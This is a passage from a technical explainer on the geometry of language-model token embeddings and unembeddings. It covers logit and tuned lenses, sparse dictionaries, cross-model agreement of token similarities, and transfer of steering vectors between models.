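Ranking tokens by direction alone also gives the wrong order. Z points in the same direction as h but gets the lowest score because its row is so short. Normalisation fixes only the length of the final vector, so row lengths still affect the scores. In GPT-2, the final normalisation also adds a fixed vector β, which contributes e_i·β to token i's score whatever the prompt. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses e_i·β to estimate how readily the model produces each token, and finds that tokens with low values tend to have long rows.

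Besides removing length, normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which changes the angles between vectors. In the Gemma 2 model that *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines, these weights range from about −0.1 to 82.5. The angle between a raw state and an unembedding row can therefore differ greatly from the angle after normalisation, which determines the score.

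People disagree about how much normalisation matters to this argument. One person reported that small transformers without it behave roughly the same, and suggested that the loss favours directions because it depends only on differences between scores. Another replied that length also affects those differences, and that without normalisation the layers could also use the length of the residual stream.

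Another problem with treating unembedding rows as directions is that their angles from the origin are partly arbitrary. In an untied model, subtracting the same vector from every row doesn't change the output. If we subtract (2, 2) from every row in the example, every score falls by 4 and the probabilities stay the same, but the winning token, Y, becomes the zero vector and has no direction.

The gap between two tokens' scores depends on the difference between their rows in the unembedding. It equals (e_i − e_j)·h, which is at most |e_i − e_j|·|h|, so tokens whose rows are close get similar scores in every context. This makes Euclidean distance a reasonable way to compare two rows, though it poorly predicts which token a state will produce.

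### Every vector has nearest tokens

A list of nearest tokens can look meaningful by chance. In an informal test on GPT-2 Large, someone drew random vectors and listed the ten tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each. Most lists had no obvious theme. One contained both "female" and "alt", whose vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.06. But in perhaps one list in five, many of the tokens had something in common, such as being third-person singular verbs.

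This is roughly what high-dimensional geometry predicts. GPT-2 Large's embeddings have 1,280 dimensions, so a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost every token. If the 50,257 tokens pointed in independent directions, the best match would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.12. The other top matches would mostly come from unrelated groups of tokens, but a vector that points slightly towards a tight group will have several of that group's members among its top matches.

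A list of neighbouring tokens needs a random baseline. A researcher could compare the similarity of the best match with the typical best match for random vectors of the same length. They could also have someone judge whether each list has a theme, without knowing which lists are real and which are random. If a fifth of the random lists seem to have a theme, one themed list from a real vector is weak evidence.

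Very short vectors need a different check. *Backward Lens* (2024), which converts gradients into tokens, warns that vectors close to zero produce much the same tokens as the zero vector. In GPT-2, the fixed vector β would explain this, since it is nearly all that remains when the input is tiny. To avoid the problem, the paper rescales each vector before reading it.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

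lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(h)),

where W is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and tried it on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers.

The early layers often give nonsense, the middle layers give plausible guesses, and the later layers refine them. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gives "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". From the first layer onwards, the readings look more like the final output than the input, so nostalgebraist concluded that the model quickly discards the input and then works "in predictive space".

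An addendum to the post weakens this conclusion. The input token often still ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, well above the bottom. The injectivity theorem from the section on the residual stream also implies that the state almost surely still identifies the whole prompt. The lens shows which tokens a state resembles under the unembedding, but the state can contain much more information.

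The lens works only because the layers use roughly the same coordinates. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer, undo the rotation before using them, and compute exactly the same output, but the lens would show nonsense. nostalgebraist suggests that real models mostly don't do this because each layer adds a small update to the existing vector.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens gives poor readings for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token is often the input token. The lens is also biased. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differs from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

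The tuned lens instead replaces h with A·h + b before reading it. The matrix A and vector b are trained separately for each layer to make the readings match the model's final output as closely as possible. This greatly reduces the bias and makes the readings better predictions of the next token.

### One state, several readings

The output of a learned lens also depends on the text researchers use to fit it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It measures how a small change to a state at one layer affects the final-layer states at the same and later positions, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. To read a state h, the lens applies the unembedding to J·h.

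*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted such lenses separately to English and Chinese text, then used them to read the same states. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" as the top token at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses disagreed about the top token on 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted to different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%.

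These lenses used 100 texts each, fewer than in the original recipe, but in Qwen the disagreement was about as common with 300 texts. So an English token in a lens reading is poor evidence that the model is "thinking in English", an inference that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had drawn from a Chinese prompt.

The reading also depends on which unembedding is used. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes a state from early in Pythia-1B's training, after "The keys to the cabinet". The state favours "is" when read with the unembedding from the same point in training, but "are" when read with the fully trained one. In Pythia-6.9B, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the states whether the subject was singular or plural by step 512, when the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

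Some vectors have clear effects on a model but no readable tokens. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a steering vector that makes a model more cautious, and many of its top tokens are words for caution in several languages. The vectors for the paper's other tasks do not seem interpretable in this way. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) likewise describes vectors that make a model perform a task even though the logit lens does not reveal the task's answers. Readable top tokens can suggest what a vector does, but a vector without them may still affect the model.

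The Jacobian lens gives every token a vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors may span the entire residual stream. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define their "J-space" as the set of sums of at most k token vectors with non-negative weights. For the four-token table from the first section and k = 1, this set consists of four rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, so it is not a linear subspace.

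### A dictionary for the embedding table

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds vectors from its learned dictionary and how few entries it needs for each. Using the embedding table itself as the dictionary would be a perfect solution for token embeddings by those standards, but a useless one.

For the four-token table, that dictionary has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The code for ab is its one-hot vector, (0, 0, 0, 1). The autoencoder rebuilds every row exactly from a single entry, but it shows nothing about how the tokens relate, not even that a and c are opposites. This solution doesn't work in the later layers because there are far more states than dictionary entries.

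The problem can arise at realistic sizes. The Ministral-3-8B unembedding has 131,072 rows, and the larger dictionary that He and colleagues trained on it has the same number of entries. That dictionary uses up to 256 entries per row and accounts for 89% of the variance. If no two rows point the same way from the centroid, a dictionary with one entry per token would account for 100% using one entry per row, so a better reconstruction does not necessarily mean a better explanation.

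One way round the problem is to make the dictionary much smaller than the vocabulary. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, gave it eight entries per column, which for GPT-2 Small would be 6,144 entries for 50,257 tokens. They still accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the embeddings of every model they tested. In GPT-2, the three strongest entries for "season" correspond to different groups of tokens:

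| Entry | Other tokens that use it strongly |
|---|---|
| 1 | episode, podcast, flashbacks |
| 2 | winter, autumn, Halloween |
| 3 | year, decade, months |

The plain list of tokens nearest to "season" mixes these groups and ends with odd tokens such as "Nitrome" and "StreamerBot". The dictionary is more informative here, though Deng, Tao and Benton show only two tokens in this much detail.

They also found that real embeddings need fewer active entries than random points from a standard Gaussian distribution. This result rules out a featureless cloud, but the Gaussian is a lenient baseline because the variants of one word already form tight clusters. A dictionary with one entry per cluster would need fewer active entries for real embeddings than for Gaussian points, even without finding any feature that different words share. A stricter control would keep the clusters but place them at random.

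*Successor Heads* (2023) used an even smaller dictionary, with 512 entries, to study how models get from one item in a sequence to the next. It encoded the tokens after the first feed-forward layer and found features that group numbers by their last digit (modulo 10). A dictionary with one entry per token would miss this kind of relation.

He et al. used larger dictionaries, so their results depend more on outside checks. On Qwen3.5-2B, they trained three dictionaries from different random starts. For a pair of tokens such as "bug" and "insect", each dictionary gives a group of related tokens. The third dictionary recovered 72% to 75% of the related tokens that the first two agreed on, compared with 43% to 49% for a weighted nearest-neighbour method.

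The dictionaries also split ambiguous tokens into parts. "Bug" has a single row, but some of its features contribute more to its score in texts about insects and others in texts about software. On a test with 20 ambiguous words, eight features per sense identified the right sense 90% of the time, compared with 41% when the researchers shuffled the training labels. The full final state did better, at 96%, so the features organise information about the sense that is already in that state. This explains ambiguity more simply than the idea that such tokens lie where two surfaces meet.

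More accurate reconstruction of the rows can come with worse predictions. For the smaller Gemma 4 model, E2B, a bigger dictionary raised the share of variance explained from 71% to 83%. But when the rebuilt rows replaced the unembedding, the model's top token stayed the same in only 33% of cases, compared with 62% for the smaller dictionary. Small errors in the rebuilt rows can change the top token if they lie in directions where the final vectors are large.

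Single tokens remain a problem for autoencoders in later layers. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that between 35% and 45% of the features in a widely used GPT-2 autoencoder mainly reconstruct common tokens. They added a lookup table with one vector per token, which in effect accepts the trivial solution for the part of the state that comes from the token, so the dictionary only has to explain what the context adds. The autoencoder then achieved the same accuracy with about 25% fewer active features.

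None of these dictionaries records how its entries are arranged. A dictionary could have a separate entry for each day of the week without recording their order, so Engels and colleagues had to group dictionary vectors to find the circle of weekdays. The embedding table is a good place to study such arrangements because it is small enough to examine completely.

### Do different models arrange tokens in the same way?

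If the arrangement of tokens reflects language rather than chance, models trained separately should have similar arrangements. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* tests this within three model families, each with a shared vocabulary. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair among the same 20,000 random tokens in each model, then correlates these similarities between models. This works even when the models have different widths.

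| Family | Table | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Tied | High |
| Llama 3 | Unembedding, including tied models | High |
| Llama 3 | Input embeddings of the untied models | Low |
| Gemma 2 | Tied | Low |

The Llama 3 result fits the earlier finding that a tied table is mainly an unembedding. Untied input rows may agree less because they get far fewer updates, but the paper doesn't establish the cause, and the low agreement in Gemma 2 shows that tying alone doesn't explain the difference. Fine-tuning a Llama 3 model to follow instructions hardly changes the arrangement, with correlations near 1.

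Token similarities can match closely across models for reasons unrelated to meaning. Suppose that each row is a shared direction times an amount that depends on the token's frequency, plus a random part. The cosine similarity between two tokens is then high when both amounts are large and low when both are small. Models trained on similar text would have matching patterns of similarity even if their tables had nothing else in common. The shared offset in tied tables trained with Adam could produce such a pattern. Removing the shared direction from each table before comparing them would show how much agreement remains.

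This objection applies less to the paper's comparison of each token's ten nearest neighbours, which shows strong agreement even in Gemma 2 and in the input embeddings of Llama 3. Two models can evidently group the same tokens together but place the groups differently.

### Moving a steering vector between models

The same paper uses the agreement between unembeddings to transfer steering vectors from one model to another, with a method called Emb2Emb. The method takes the unembedding rows of 100,000 random tokens in both models and finds the matrix A that best maps the first model's rows onto the second's. If v is a steering vector for the first model, A·v is the candidate steering vector for the second.

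For Llama 3, the test used seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate rewards. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. In most cases, steering vectors from the 1B and 3B models shifted the 8B model's answers much as its own did. Transferred vectors also reduced toxic text in GPT-2 models, in most cases about as well as the models' own vectors.

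The tokens nearest to the transferred vectors often remain readable. The 8B model's vector for immediate rewards, when reversed, has "wait", "waits" and "waiting" among its nearest tokens. After the move to the 3B model, its nearest tokens are "two", "Wait", "waiting" and "three".

This is good evidence that a linear map between unembeddings preserves something useful, but it does not show that the models share a geometry in the strict sense. A linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it can succeed even when angles and distances differ. The paper compares transferred vectors with the target model's own vectors and with no steering, but not with vectors from a map fitted to mismatched tokens. It also tests transfer only within model families that share a tokeniser.

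A map from the 1B model has 2,048 columns, so it reaches at most half of the 8B model's 4,096 dimensions. Because the map is learned from tokens, it is also least reliable in directions where tokens vary little. This may be why Kielian and colleagues failed to move speech vectors between models, since those vectors lie largely in such directions. Steering vectors for behaviours that have obvious words, such as "wait", are probably easy to move.

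### What a claim about geometry should state

"Token embeddings have a low-dimensional geometry shared across models" sounds like one claim, but whether it is true depends on four choices.

- **Which set of vectors.** The unembeddings of Llama 3 8B and 70B agree closely, while their input embeddings do not. Internal states, soft prompts and blends of tokens are different sets again.
- **Which measure of distance.** Distance, dot product and cosine similarity each picked a different winner in the three-token example. For cosine similarity, one must also state the origin.
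- **Which scale.** GPT-2's estimated local dimension is far higher at small radii than at larger ones. Gemma 2 models agree about a token's ten nearest neighbours but not about the arrangement of the whole vocabulary.
- **Which baseline.** A local dimension well below the number of columns looks low until one learns that a random cloud gives a similar value.

A claim that states all four is narrower, but anyone with the relevant token tables could test it. One such claim is that, among 20,000 random tokens, the cosine similarities between unembedding rows, measured from the centroid, correlate more strongly between Llama 3 8B and 70B than they would if the two tables shared only their token frequencies.
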